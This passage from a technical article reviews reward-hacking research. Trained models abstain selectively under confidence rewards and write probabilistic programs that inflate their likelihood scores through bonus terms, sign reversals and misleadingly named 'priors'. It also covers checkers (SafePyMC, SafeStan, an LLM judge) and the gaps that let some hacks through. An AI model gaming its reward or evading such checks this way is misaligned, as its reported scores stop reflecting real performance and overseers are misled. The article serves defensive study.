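Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with these rewards. DeepMath-103K is a set of mathematics problems. For the modified HotpotQA, they removed two of each question's sources at random, and questions that lost relevant sources are harder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Where there are three figures, they are for easy, medium and hard questions, in that order.

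| Reward | DeepMath-103K | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier alone or log alone | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + log | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 53.3 / 40.6 / 42.6 | 62.7 / 42.0 / 20.9 | 65.4 |
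| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 65.0 |

Without a reward for correctness, the model stopped answering correctly. With correctness plus the log score, accuracy collapsed on DeepMath but fell by only one point on the original HotpotQA. On the modified HotpotQA, the version trained with twice the Brier score lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. We would expect this pattern from a model that tries to answer when it is fairly sure and gives up when it is not. Some of its final answers were ones such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

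Selective hacking is harder to notice than a complete collapse. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may even rise during training while the model gives up on some questions, because it keeps improving on the others.

The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.648 show where a model has an incentive to give up, but they do not predict when it will. On the hard questions in BigMath, another mathematics set, the model trained only for correctness was right 32.3% of the time, which is below both thresholds. The version trained with twice the Brier score still got 31.9% right, and the log version 27.5%. The hard questions may include some the model finds easy and others it cannot do, so some of these attempts may have been worthwhile. The model may also have rarely sampled a deliberate non-answer. Tan and colleagues leave the question to future work.

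Their modified HotpotQA results also differ from those in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The log version of the 3-billion-parameter model lost two thirds of its accuracy even on easy questions, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier experiment, trained on similar data, lost very little. Missing evidence in the earlier test can't fully explain this difference, which probably comes from the model or the training details.

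The scaled-down log reward showed no sign of hacking, although it fails the third check on the full range of confidences. It multiplies the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, so a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at any confidence above 1/203. The model output its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the scoring program converted 0 to 1/202. At that lowest permitted confidence, the reward is 0 for a right answer and −0.0009 for a wrong one, compared with −4.31 and −0.005 without the scaling. The scaled reward is therefore safe at every confidence the model can use, partly because the range is limited, as it is with clipping.

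A non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy. One scheme that passes all three checks gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. On DeepMath, the model trained with it got 33.1%, 22.6% and 29.2% of the easy, medium and hard questions right, far below the other schemes that pass. This may be because the scheme gives little reward for moderately good answers. An honest answer with a 40% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.4 under a reward for correctness alone.

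Tan and colleagues also compared safe rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. Models trained with rewards that penalise overconfidence less were generally more overconfident, and the reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers disturbed the results. A designer who cannot expect perfect calibration can therefore choose whether to tolerate more overconfidence or more underconfidence.

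### Rewards for abstaining

Another way to discourage guessing is to let the model say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, proposes that tests state a confidence target in their instructions. In the version that Tan and colleagues use, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the target. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns

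p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so guessing pays only if the model is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want existing tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to state their targets openly. A single model can then do best at every target by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is too low.

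Tan and colleagues show that stating a confidence amounts to taking many such tests at once. Suppose that a grader runs a test at every target t between 0 and 1 and gives each test a weight w(t). A model that states a confidence c counts as answering every test whose target is below c and abstaining from the rest. Its total reward is

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer, and

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

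With the weights w(t) = 2(1 − t), the first integral is 1 − (1 − c)² and the second gives −c². These are the RLCR rewards for right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable scheme is a mixture of this kind, apart from constants added to f and g. The constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

This form shows why a model has no incentive to give up. Stating a confidence of 0 means abstaining from every test and getting no reward, while an honest attempt enters only the tests on which the model expects to gain. The log version can't be written this way because its weights would be 1/t, and their total near t = 0 is infinite.

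A reward with a single target teaches a model much less about confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* compares the RLCR model with one that earned 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Both were 62.1% accurate on HotpotQA, but the second model's calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the RLCR model. Its training had taught it only whether its chance of being right was above or below one half. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because this model had never practised stating a confidence and had to be told not to abstain during the test. Rewarding abstention can also slow learning, because a model that stops attempting hard questions gets no chance to improve on them.

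Even a safe reward does not determine what a model should do when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. RLCR rewards a guess with an honest, very low confidence at least as much as a refusal graded as wrong. If the grader instead treats "not enough information" as the right answer, the model should give that answer with high confidence. Tan and colleagues do not settle which is better.

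### Several answers to one question

A doctor who sees a patient with fever and abdominal pain may want a list of possible diagnoses instead of the single most likely one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to this case. The model writes K answers in one text, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the K confidences. A separate format reward enforces that the answers are different.

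The reward sums correctness over the K answers but averages the Brier penalty, so each answer earns a full point for being right and incurs only 1/K of the usual Brier penalty. RLCR with a single answer is safe up to a full Brier penalty, so the one-third penalty used with three answers is well within the safe range.

They trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three datasets and compared it with an RLCR model that gives one answer at a time, sampled three times.

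| Dataset | Right answers per set: one at a time → together | First answer right | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus (medical diagnosis) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA with missing evidence | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 1,782 → 622 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 518 → 251 |

The lists contained more right answers and used fewer than half as many tokens, mainly because separate samples repeat much of the same reasoning and often reach the same answer. But on the medical questions, the first answer in the list was right less often than the one-at-a-time model's answer.

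Calibration was good on the medical questions, where the calibration error for the first answer was 0.01. On HotpotQA the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model that gives one answer at a time. The three confidences tended to add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right, although the lists contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. An honest report would leave some probability for answers that are not on the list. The format reward here allowed any total up to 1, and a lower total would have scored better. Puri and colleagues attribute the high totals to a strong tendency the model already had, which training did not explore enough to overcome.

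### Forecasts that people act on

A published forecast can also change the event it describes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if it matches the probabilities that hold once it is published. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts a bank run, and readers consult the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money.

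Suppose the chance of a run is 0.2 plus half the published probability. The only fixed point is 0.4, and its expected Brier score is −0.24. Publishing 0 is inaccurate but has a better expected score, −0.20, because it reduces the chance of a run to 0.2, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that strictly proper scores can reward such manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score can do so, and that under mild assumptions the best report is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, a score can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit, but the penalty for the same mistake must then vary exponentially across probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations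 with five outcomes and the Brier score, the distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

They suggest training that holds the outcome probabilities fixed while it improves the report, then updates those probabilities and repeats. If this process settles, the result is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probabilities it produces. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses epidemics to show that some events have no fixed point. If officials order distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds 0.5, and distancing always works, every forecast is wrong. A separate forecast for each possible action can be correct, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

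The forecaster can then try to influence the action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which a good outcome has a 50% chance under one action and 25% under another. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected log score of −0.69. Reporting only 20% for the first action leads to the second action instead and raises the expected score to −0.56.

Hudson proposes rewarding each forecaster with their own score minus the average score of their rivals. Choosing a more predictable action then raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains an advantage by steering the choice. Hudson proves that, if all the forecasters know the true probabilities and the rule for choosing actions is suitable, every equilibrium leads to the best action and honest forecasts about it. In a simulation with eight actions, this reward also reduced manipulation that a model had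 already learned. Boeken and colleagues instead score a single forecaster by an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it, which removes the reward for making the event more predictable.

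## Models that write their own probability programs: the likelihood hacking experiments of 2026

Karwowski and colleagues trained language models to write probabilistic programs, which are statistical models written as code, instead of outputting a few numbers as in most of the experiments so far. The models received a log score as the reward. Some of their programs gave the possible data sets a total probability far above 1.

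### A coin in two lines

Nearly the simplest statistical model, according to van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, describes a coin that may be biased. If every bias is equally likely, it needs two lines:

```
p = sample(uniform(0, 1))
observe(y, bernoulli(p))
```

The first line draws the coin's bias p, its unknown probability of heads. The second weights that draw by the probability of the actual flip y, which is p for heads and 1 − p for tails. If y is heads, the average weight over all possible draws is ∫ p dp = ½. This average is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the program assigns to the data when the bias is unknown.

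For three flips, the program repeats the second line once per flip. A sequence with k heads has the marginal likelihood ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)³⁻ᵏ dp, which is 1/4 for three heads or three tails and 1/12 for each of the six mixed sequences. The eight likelihoods sum to 1, so they form a valid report on the eight possible sequences. The logarithm of the likelihood of the actual sequence is therefore an ordinary log score, either −1.39 or −2.48 nats.

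### One number for a whole model

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) gives an example in which a coin lands heads in 14 of 20 flips. A program that assumes a fair coin gives such a sequence a log score of −13.86, and a program with an unknown bias gives it −13.61, so the data slightly favour the unknown bias. The difference is small because the marginal likelihood averages over all values of the bias, including those that fit badly, which lowers the more flexible program's score.

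A program with p fixed at 0.7 scores −12.22. If someone chose 0.7 after seeing the flips, the program is overfitted, but its probabilities still sum to 1, and new flips would expose the mistake. Likelihood hacking is a different fault that new data don't correct.

The marginal likelihood is attractive for automated science because it scores programs with quite different structures on one scale without a human judge. Van de Meent and colleagues write that most of the effort in a Bayesian analysis used to go into redesigning the model, and that each redesign often needed its own hand-built algorithm for the calculations. Probabilistic programming languages automate those calculations, and language models can now propose the designs.

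Domke used the open model Llama-3.3-70B without any further training, sampling 1,024 programs for most problems and averaging their predictions, with each program weighted by its estimated marginal likelihood. On a record of 22 rainy and dry days, a single program dominated the weighted average, moving the predicted chance of rain on the next day from 0.57, the unweighted average, to 0.79. A program with an inflated likelihood could dominate in the same way. If 1,024 programs fitted the data equally well but one had its log marginal likelihood inflated by 10 nats, that program would get 96% of the weight.

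### Terms that a program can add at will

Stan and PyMC, two widely used probabilistic programming languages, let a program change its own likelihood. According to *Increment log density*, a page of the Stan manual, the statement `target +=` adds the value of any expression to the program's log density, and a user can write an entire model this way. Stan needs the density only up to a constant factor, because the exact constant is often slow or impossible to compute.

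This freedom is harmless in ordinary use, where people want to learn which values of p are plausible given the data, because multiplying every weight by 10,000 leaves the relative weights of those values unchanged. But the multiplication also raises the marginal likelihood by a factor of 10,000, which adds 9.21 nats to its logarithm.

PyMC has a similar construct called `pm.Potential`. PyMC's documentation includes legitimate uses for it, such as ruling out negative values. In one example, the program adds log(1/m) for an unknown maximum m between 1 and 100, to make large values of m less likely. This reduces the program's mass to about 0.047, which would lower its reward by 3.07 nats. According to the documentation, PyMC ignores these terms when it simulates data from a program, so simulated coin flips from an inflated program could look normal.

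Programs can also lose mass by accident. Domke points out that when a programmer restricts a bell curve centered at zero to positive values, Stan does not rescale the remaining half, so the mass is ½ and the score is 0.69 nats too low.

### When a program counts as hacking

Z(y) is the marginal likelihood that a program gives to a possible data set y. The program's mass M is the sum of Z(y) over all possible data sets, or the integral if the data are continuous. Karwowski and colleagues say that a program hacks the likelihood if M differs from 1.

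As with any unnormalised report, a program with total probability mass M adds log M to its log score whatever the data are. The definition of likelihood hacking also covers masses below 1, so it includes PyMC's example with the unknown maximum, although that example lowers the score and its author had an honest purpose. Because the definition depends only on a program's arithmetic, a high count of hacks does not by itself mean that a model gained from them.

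### Four ways to change the mass

The table applies four changes to the coin program. The "heads" and "tails" columns give Z for a single flip.

| Change | Heads | Tails | Mass, one flip | Mass, three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Observe every flip twice | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Add two copies of the distribution | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Add a bonus of ln 10 to the log density | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
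| Set p equal to the flip | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

If a program observes the same coin flip twice, the flip's probability is squared. The probabilities of the two outcomes then sum to p² + (1 − p)², which is never above 1, so the score falls. With continuous data, observing a value twice can raise the score. Under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the total mass over all possible values becomes 0.28/σ, which exceeds 1 when σ is below 0.28 and grows without limit as the curve narrows. Since the value of σ depends on the unit of measurement, so does whether the mass exceeds 1.

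A valid mixture of two distributions weights each density by its share, such as one half. If the program adds the two densities without these weights, each data point doubles the total probability mass. This raises the log-likelihood by 0.69 nats per point compared with an equal mixture, or 69 nats for a hundred points.

A constant bonus c multiplies the mass by eᶜ. The bonus can also be a function b(p) of the unknown bias p. For any fixed p, the weights without the bonus sum to 1 over all possible data sets, so with the bonus the mass becomes the average of e^(b(p)) over the program's draws of p. If b(p) = −ln p and p is drawn uniformly, the mass is the average of 1/p, which is infinite.

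The program in the last row of the table computes its parameter from the flip it is supposed to predict, so it gives probability 1 to whatever happened. Its total mass is too high, but its score on coin flips cannot rise above 0 because no single flip has a weight above 1. Scores on continuous data have no such limit. If a program centres a bell curve on each observed value, the density is 0.4/σ at every possible outcome, so the total mass is infinite and the score rises as σ shrinks.

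One program from the training runs used a formula that obscured this trick. It took the logit of the flip, ln(y/(1 − y)), divided it by the sum of two unknown quantities, and converted the result back into a probability, p. The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so the division has no effect and p equals the flip.

### Training on three coin flips

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, to write PyMC programs for three yes-or-no data points. At each step they gave it five prompts and sampled 160 programs for each, up to 800 in total. The reward was an estimate of the log marginal likelihood, capped at +20 nats to keep training stable. Because the data have only eight possible sequences, a program that assigns them valid probabilities can never score above 0. The researchers updated the model with GRPO, for 29 steps in one run and 28 in another.

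With only eight possible sequences, the researchers could measure a program's mass directly. They ran the program on each sequence, estimated Z from many weighted random draws, and added the eight estimates. They flagged the program if log M was more than 0.05 from 0, meaning that the mass was off by more than about 5%. The tolerance allows for sampling error, so a program that passes can still be slightly inflated. The computation also grows quickly with the number of flips, since 20 flips would require more than a million estimates.

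| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with a `pm.Potential` term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the +20 cap | 5 | 12 |
| Highest share to fail one mass check | 12.5% | 20.0% |

The researchers checked between five and ten programs every five steps. At step 5 they found one non-normalised program among eight in each run. Such programs therefore appeared early, but eight programs are too few to estimate their frequency well, because one in eight is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 50%. In a larger sample from six runs without safeguards, the eight-sequence check flagged 11 of 961 programs, or 1.1%.

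The evidence that the highest rewards came from hacking is much stronger. A reward of +7 nats means the program gave one sequence a "probability" of about 1,100. Every program that scored above +3 contained a bonus term. The researchers audited 108 programs with positive rewards, including two from unfinished final steps. They found direct evidence of excess mass, or a lower bound that implied it, in 86 of them. The calculations for the other 22 were numerically inconclusive.

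### How much the training contributed

According to the published abstract, training pushed violation rates well above those of untrained models. The comparison is loose because the seven untrained models sampled did not include Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers trained. The researchers sampled 200 programs from each of the seven, and an automatic classifier flagged 0.79% of all the programs as exploits. The rates ranged from zero for two large Qwen models to 2.0% for Mistral 7B.

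The percentages being compared are also measured differently. The 4.6% and 3.6% include every valid program with a `pm.Potential` term, some of which may be harmless, while the 0.79% is a share of all outputs, valid or not. As shares of all outputs, the trained model's figures are 3.5% and 2.7%. These figures cover whole runs, so they do not show whether the terms became more common during training. The researchers' list of exploits includes one from step 0, with a reward of +7.62, and two from step 1, so the model could write such programs with little or no training.

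The prompt made the exploits easier to find because its list of allowed constructs included the ones the model abused. Similarly, the prompt in the toy task told the model that it could answer −1 with a confidence of 0. The experiment shows that a model will exploit constructs it has been told it can use, but not that it will search for exploits on its own. Removing those constructs from the prompt may not be enough, though. Domke's prompt told Llama never to write `target +=`, but Llama still wrote it often, probably because so much example code contains it.

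Hacking did not take over despite rewards of +20, probably partly because programs with positive rewards were scarce. The two runs compared programs within about 285 groups and produced only 106 programs with positive rewards, so at least 179 groups contained none for the algorithm to reinforce. Standard GRPO also ignores the size of an isolated reward because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If 159 programs in a group have the same score and one scores higher, that one is 12.6 standard deviations above the mean whether its reward is +3 or +20. This still pushes the model strongly towards the hack, so hacking might have taken over in longer runs.

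### Bonuses named as priors and regularisers

The table shows six of the ten patterns of `pm.Potential` terms that Karwowski and colleagues catalogue. In it, p is the coin's bias. The table omits the small constants that prevent division by zero where they don't matter.

| Term added to the log density | Size in nats | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −ln(0.0001) − ln(0.9999) | 9.21 always | +8.39 |
| ln(1 + e^(−10 logit p)) | 0.69 at p = 0.5, about 50 at p = 0.007 | +20 (cap) |
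| A switch that favours p near 0.5 | +10 near 0.5, −1,000 elsewhere | +5.36 |
| −10 ln p | 6.9 at p = 0.5, 69 at p = 0.001 | +20 (cap) |
| −ln p − ln(1 − p) | at least 1.39 | +11.08 |
| ln(d + 1), where d is the number of flips | 1.39 always | −0.51 |

The constant in the first row exceeds the total reward, since the rest of the program scored −0.82. The pattern −ln p − ln(1 − p) appeared in three programs across the two runs, at steps 6 and 7. The bonus for the number of flips is easy to miss because the total reward stayed below 0. A scorer who rejected only positive rewards would accept that program, although its mass is about 4.

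Some of the added terms had names that suggested a legitimate purpose. The −10 ln p term was named "bias_prior", and another program's term, −10 ln|p − 0.5| with a small constant inside the logarithm, was named "regularisation". A regulariser normally subtracts something from the score to discourage extreme parameters, but this one adds at least 6.9 nats for every value of p and 138 nats at p = 0.5. The names would mislead a reader who skimmed the code, but they are poor evidence of an intention to deceive. People often use `pm.Potential` for real priors and regularisers, so a model trained on their code would probably use such names anyway.

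A quick numerical check can miss other bonuses. One program kept two separate estimates of the bias, p₁ and p₂, and added ln p₁ − ln p₂. At a typical draw the estimates are similar and the bonus is close to 0, but the mass depends on the average of p₁/p₂, which can be well above 1. If each estimate is independently 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chances, the average ratio is 2.8. The actual program reached +9.83 nats. Evaluating the bonus at a single draw missed the extra mass, which showed up only in the calculation over all draws.

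A program can also contain suspicious code that doesn't affect its score. One program that hit the cap observed the flips twice, once as draws from a flat density between 0 and 1 and once as coin flips. The flat density is 1 at both 0 and 1, so observing the flips that way added nothing to the score. The whole gain came from a −10 ln p term in the same program.

### Regression programs that reward bad fits

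The researchers found similar behaviour when they trained Qwen3-4B on a regression problem with three predictors. At step 11, one program added ln σ − 1 to its log density, where σ is the size of the noise. A comment described the term as a prior that would make the model easier to identify. The term multiplies the density by σ/e. The program drew σ from a half-Cauchy distribution, which has an infinite mean, so the program's mass is also infinite.

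In a longer experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder to write Stan programs that predict y from x with a single slope. Training ran for 200 steps with 256 programs each. Every program saw eight training points, and its reward was the average log density it gave to eight new points, which the scorer added one at a time:

log Z(training points and one new point) − log Z(training points).

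The noise had a standard deviation of 2.3, so even a forecaster who knew the true slope would average only −2.25 nats. The average program scored −2.86, but one program scored 1,841.57 before any cap.

That program computed the prediction errors and added their squares to the log density, whereas ordinary regression subtracts them. With the sign reversed, worse predictions score higher, so the worst-fitting slope dominates the calculation. The reward was finite only because the scorer considered slopes within a fixed range. That reward corresponds to predictions that miss by about 43 units, nearly twenty times the standard deviation of the noise. Testing on new points did not help, since the program misses those by as much. Other programs with the same sign reversal appeared in batches 10 and 28.

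These programs kept appearing, but the model never learned to write them reliably. The share of groups that contained a hack seemed to rise during training, though the 95% confidence interval for the trend included zero. Meanwhile the outputs converged on a few correct programs with ordinary scores, until only about 5% of the programs were distinct. Karwowski and colleagues consider this loss of variety the main obstacle to learning the hack. They did not have time to try methods that preserve variety or reuse rare successes. Those methods might help a model find better legitimate programs, but they would also make it more likely to learn the hacks.

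The prompts again contained hints. The researchers rotated through eight system prompts, and one recommended unnormalised density terms as a "compact high-score pattern", with an example that scored every data point twice. The example's bell curves had standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, which gives a mass of 0.36 per new point rather than 1. Copying it would therefore have lowered the reward, and the model still had to find a version that raised it.

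### Other models and other groups

All the training evidence comes from one group and from models in the Qwen family, so hacking may look rarer than it would be in other models. In *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI describe trying to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. They found it harder than expected and suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to the next. When they trained models on examples instead, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. Ordinary coding problems differ from probabilistic programs, so this is only a reason to repeat the coin experiment with GPT-OSS.

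No other group appears to have published such a replication since Karwowski and colleagues released the work in March 2026 and presented it at a conference on uncertainty in AI that August. Domke's earlier study offers a limited comparison with a model that received no reward. After rejecting every program that contained `target +=`, Domke spot-checked the high-weight programs for three other ways of breaking normalisation and found only a handful of cases.

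## Languages and checks that keep a program inside the domain, 2026

Karwowski and colleagues proposed preventing likelihood hacking by changing the language in which the model writes. Every program in their safe language has a mass of 1, just as a softmax layer's probabilities sum to 1 whatever its parameters, so the scorer does not have to measure each program's mass.

Researchers had already built such languages for narrower purposes. In *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019) designed one that describes a time series as a combination of trends, cycles and noise. Every expression in it defines a bell curve in several dimensions, which has a mass of 1. Their method also requires an upper limit on the likelihood that any expression can give a data set. The safe language allows many more kinds of program and guarantees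 a mass of 1, but it doesn't limit the likelihood.

### Three rules

1. A program must observe each data point exactly once, and it cannot use the value before then. Afterwards the value is an ordinary variable.
2. A program cannot add its own terms to the score, as `pm.Potential` does in PyMC and `target +=` does in Stan.
3. A program cannot add two densities together, though it can mix them with weights that sum to 1.

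The rule about data stops a program from observing a flip twice, setting the coin's bias equal to the flip, ignoring the data, or observing invented values. A program that ignored the flip would give weight 1 to both heads and tails, for a total mass of 2. Observing a made-up zero under a bell curve with standard deviation 0.001 would multiply the likelihood by 399, whatever the data were.

Programs can still branch, but both branches must observe the same data. In one example from Karwowski and colleagues' paper, a program tosses a fair coin to decide whether y comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 or 10. The language corrects invalid settings, replacing a negative standard deviation with 1 and a probability of 1.2 with 1.

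### The proof for two coin flips

This program follows the rules:

```
p = sample(uniform(0, 1))
a = observe(y1, bernoulli(p))
b = observe(y2, bernoulli((p + a) / 2))
```

The second flip's chance of heads depends on the first flip, which is fine because the program has already observed it. For a given p, the likelihood of both flips is q(y₁ | p) · q(y₂ | p, y₁). The marginal likelihood Z(y₁, y₂) is the average of this product over p, and the mass is the sum of Z over the four possible sequences:

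M = Σ Σ ∫ q(y₁ | p) q(y₂ | p, y₁) dp.

1. No term is negative, so we can do the sums before the integral.
2. Hold p and y₁ fixed and sum over y₂. Only the last factor changes, and it sums to 1 because it is the chance of heads plus the chance of tails for one fixed coin.
3. Now sum over y₁. The remaining factor, q(y₁ | p), sums to 1 for the same reason.
4. This leaves ∫ dp from 0 to 1, which is 1.

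The four likelihoods are 5/12 for two heads, 5/12 for two tails, and 1/12 for each mixed sequence.

If the last line used y₂ to set its own chance of heads, step 2 would add the chance of heads for one coin to the chance of tails for another, and the sum could be as high as 2. A bonus term would leave a factor that none of the sums removes. Karwowski and colleagues prove the general theorem by showing that each basic instruction has a mass of 1, and that joining valid parts or branching between them keeps the mass at 1. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

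### What the theorem restores

Every safe program has a mass of 1, so the log score's guarantee applies again. A program's expected score is lower than the true distribution's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, with no log M term that a model could raise to increase its score. The highest-scoring program is therefore the one with the smallest divergence from the true distribution, even if no program in the language matches that distribution exactly.

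The guarantee still requires the true distribution to have a density, so the three rules do not prevent spikes on rounded data. A mixture of very narrow bell curves centred on whole numbers satisfies all three. A safe program can also have an infinite density at a single point. Suppose it draws σ uniformly between 0 and 1 and then observes y under a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. At y = 0 the average density is ∫ 0.4/σ dσ, which is infinite. This is harmless if y is truly continuous, because an exact zero then has probability zero, but a zero recorded in rounded data would receive an infinite reward. The scorer can prevent this by declaring rounded data as a finite list of outcomes, for which no safe program can score above 0.

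### SafePyMC

The formal language is too small for practical work, so Karwowski and colleagues built checkers for languages used in practice. SafePyMC inspects a compiled PyMC model before the scorer runs it. It rejects models that contain a `pm.Potential` term, define custom log densities, or do not attach their observations to the supplied data.

SafePyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a collected set and accepted the one honest program tested, a coin with an unknown bias. A single honest program gives almost no evidence of how often SafePyMC would reject legitimate models. The exploits came from the highest-reward programs, nearly all of which relied on `pm.Potential`, so banning that one construct was enough to reject them. In a larger check of 37,339 valid programs from the training runs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 with positive rewards.

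Hacks that score below zero are harder to catch. The program that computed the coin's bias from the flip contains no `pm.Potential` term or custom density, and it attaches its observation to the data. It appears to satisfy all of SafePyMC's conditions, even though its mass is too high. Karwowski and colleagues say that SafePyMC can never be complete, because PyMC programs are Python programs and Python lets code alter almost any object at runtime.

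### SafeStan

Stan's more restricted syntax allows stronger checks. SafeStan checks a Stan program without running it and forbids `target +=` and related commands. Each observed variable must appear in exactly one scoring statement, with a built-in distribution, before the program uses it for anything else. Each parameter must have exactly one prior, and neither priors nor observations can appear inside a loop. SafeStan is designed to ensure that every program that passes the full check, which includes a modified compiler, has a mass of 1. But it is a prototype, and the theorem covers only the formal language.

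Karwowski and colleagues used SafeStan in a 12-step training run with 4,800 programs. The model wrote programs in PyMC, and a translator converted them to Stan for checking. 250 programs failed to run, and the rest all translated. The system penalised eight programs. A crude text filter caught five that only mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment, and the checker caught the other three, which changed the score directly, branched on the data, or did both.

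The run used only the lightweight checker, not the full compiler check, so it did not test the version designed to guarantee a mass of 1. The system also let any program that failed to translate into Stan keep its reward. No program avoided the check this way during the run, but with longer training a model could learn to do so by using PyMC features that have no Stan equivalent. Rejecting untranslatable programs would prevent this but would also penalise legitimate programs that use those features.

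### A language model as judge

In a separate 12-step run, GPT-5.2 acted as a judge and labelled each program as honest, as likelihood hacking, or as gaming the scorer in some other way. Of 9,600 programs, 9,203 ran and reached the judge, which labelled five as likelihood hacking and the rest as honest. The system deducted 100 points only when the judge's confidence was at least 0.8, so three of the five were penalized and two kept their rewards.

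One penalised program added the term ln(1 + e^(−dn)), where d is the number of flips. With three flips and n at least 1, this bonus is less than 0.05 nats, too small for the eight-sequence mass check to flag. The judge flagged the term by its kind, regardless of size. However, nobody knows how many of the judge's 9,198 "honest" verdicts were wrong. The mass check found no hacks among 420 programs sampled from training with the judge, but a true rate of up to about 0.7% is compatible with that result.

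### Did the checks suppress hacking?

According to the published abstract, SafeStan suppresses likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. The most direct evidence is the mass check, which flagged 11 of 961 sampled programs in the six runs without safeguards and none of 638 in the three runs with them. If the safeguards had no effect and the programs were independent, the chance that all 11 flagged programs would come from the runs without safeguards would be about 0.4%.

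The evidence for SafeStan alone is much weaker, because only 218 of the 638 programs came from training with it. The corresponding chance is about 10%. Programs from one run also resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger. The run tested the checker only lightly, since there were just three violations to catch in 4,800 programs. The paper's text is more cautious than its abstract and concludes that the runs establish "integration and rejection behaviour".

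The regression experiment needed no translator because Qwen2.5-Coder wrote Stan directly. SafeStan would reject every hack that Karwowski and colleagues describe from that experiment, because they all change the score with `target +=`. But these programs kept receiving high rewards during training. The listed penalties applied to programs that failed to compile or departed from the required layout, not to programs that failed SafeStan. Karwowski and colleagues do not report a matching run in which the checker removed the hacks' rewards, so the experiment cannot show what a model would learn under SafeStan.

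SafeStan would also reject an ordinary regression program that the prompts gave as an example, because the program has no prior for the slope, so a model trained with the checker would need different prompts.

### How many published models fit

To estimate how limiting the restrictions are, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 different Stan models from public sources, including textbook examples, conference talks and case studies. They asked a language model to translate each one into SafeStan without changing its meaning, then ran the accepted translations and the originals to check that the results matched.

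| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fits without changes | 315 | 27% |
| Fits after minor changes | 406 | 35% |
| Needs major changes | 442 | 38% |

The first two rows add up to 62% overall. Their combined share is 88% for the 302 case studies by the statistician Michael Betancourt and 53% for the other models.

Improper priors were the main obstacle, affecting 164 models. A flat prior over the whole number line has infinite mass, so the program has no valid marginal likelihood, even if it gives sensible parameter estimates. Another 40 models contained mixtures hand-coded with `target +=`, because Stan has no built-in command for them. Replacing flat priors with very wide ones and adding a mixture command would raise the share to a projected 79.5%.

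A flat prior is easy to replace, but the width of the new prior affects the reward. If the data determine a parameter precisely, widening its prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 1,000 lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 4.6 nats but hardly changes the parameter estimate.

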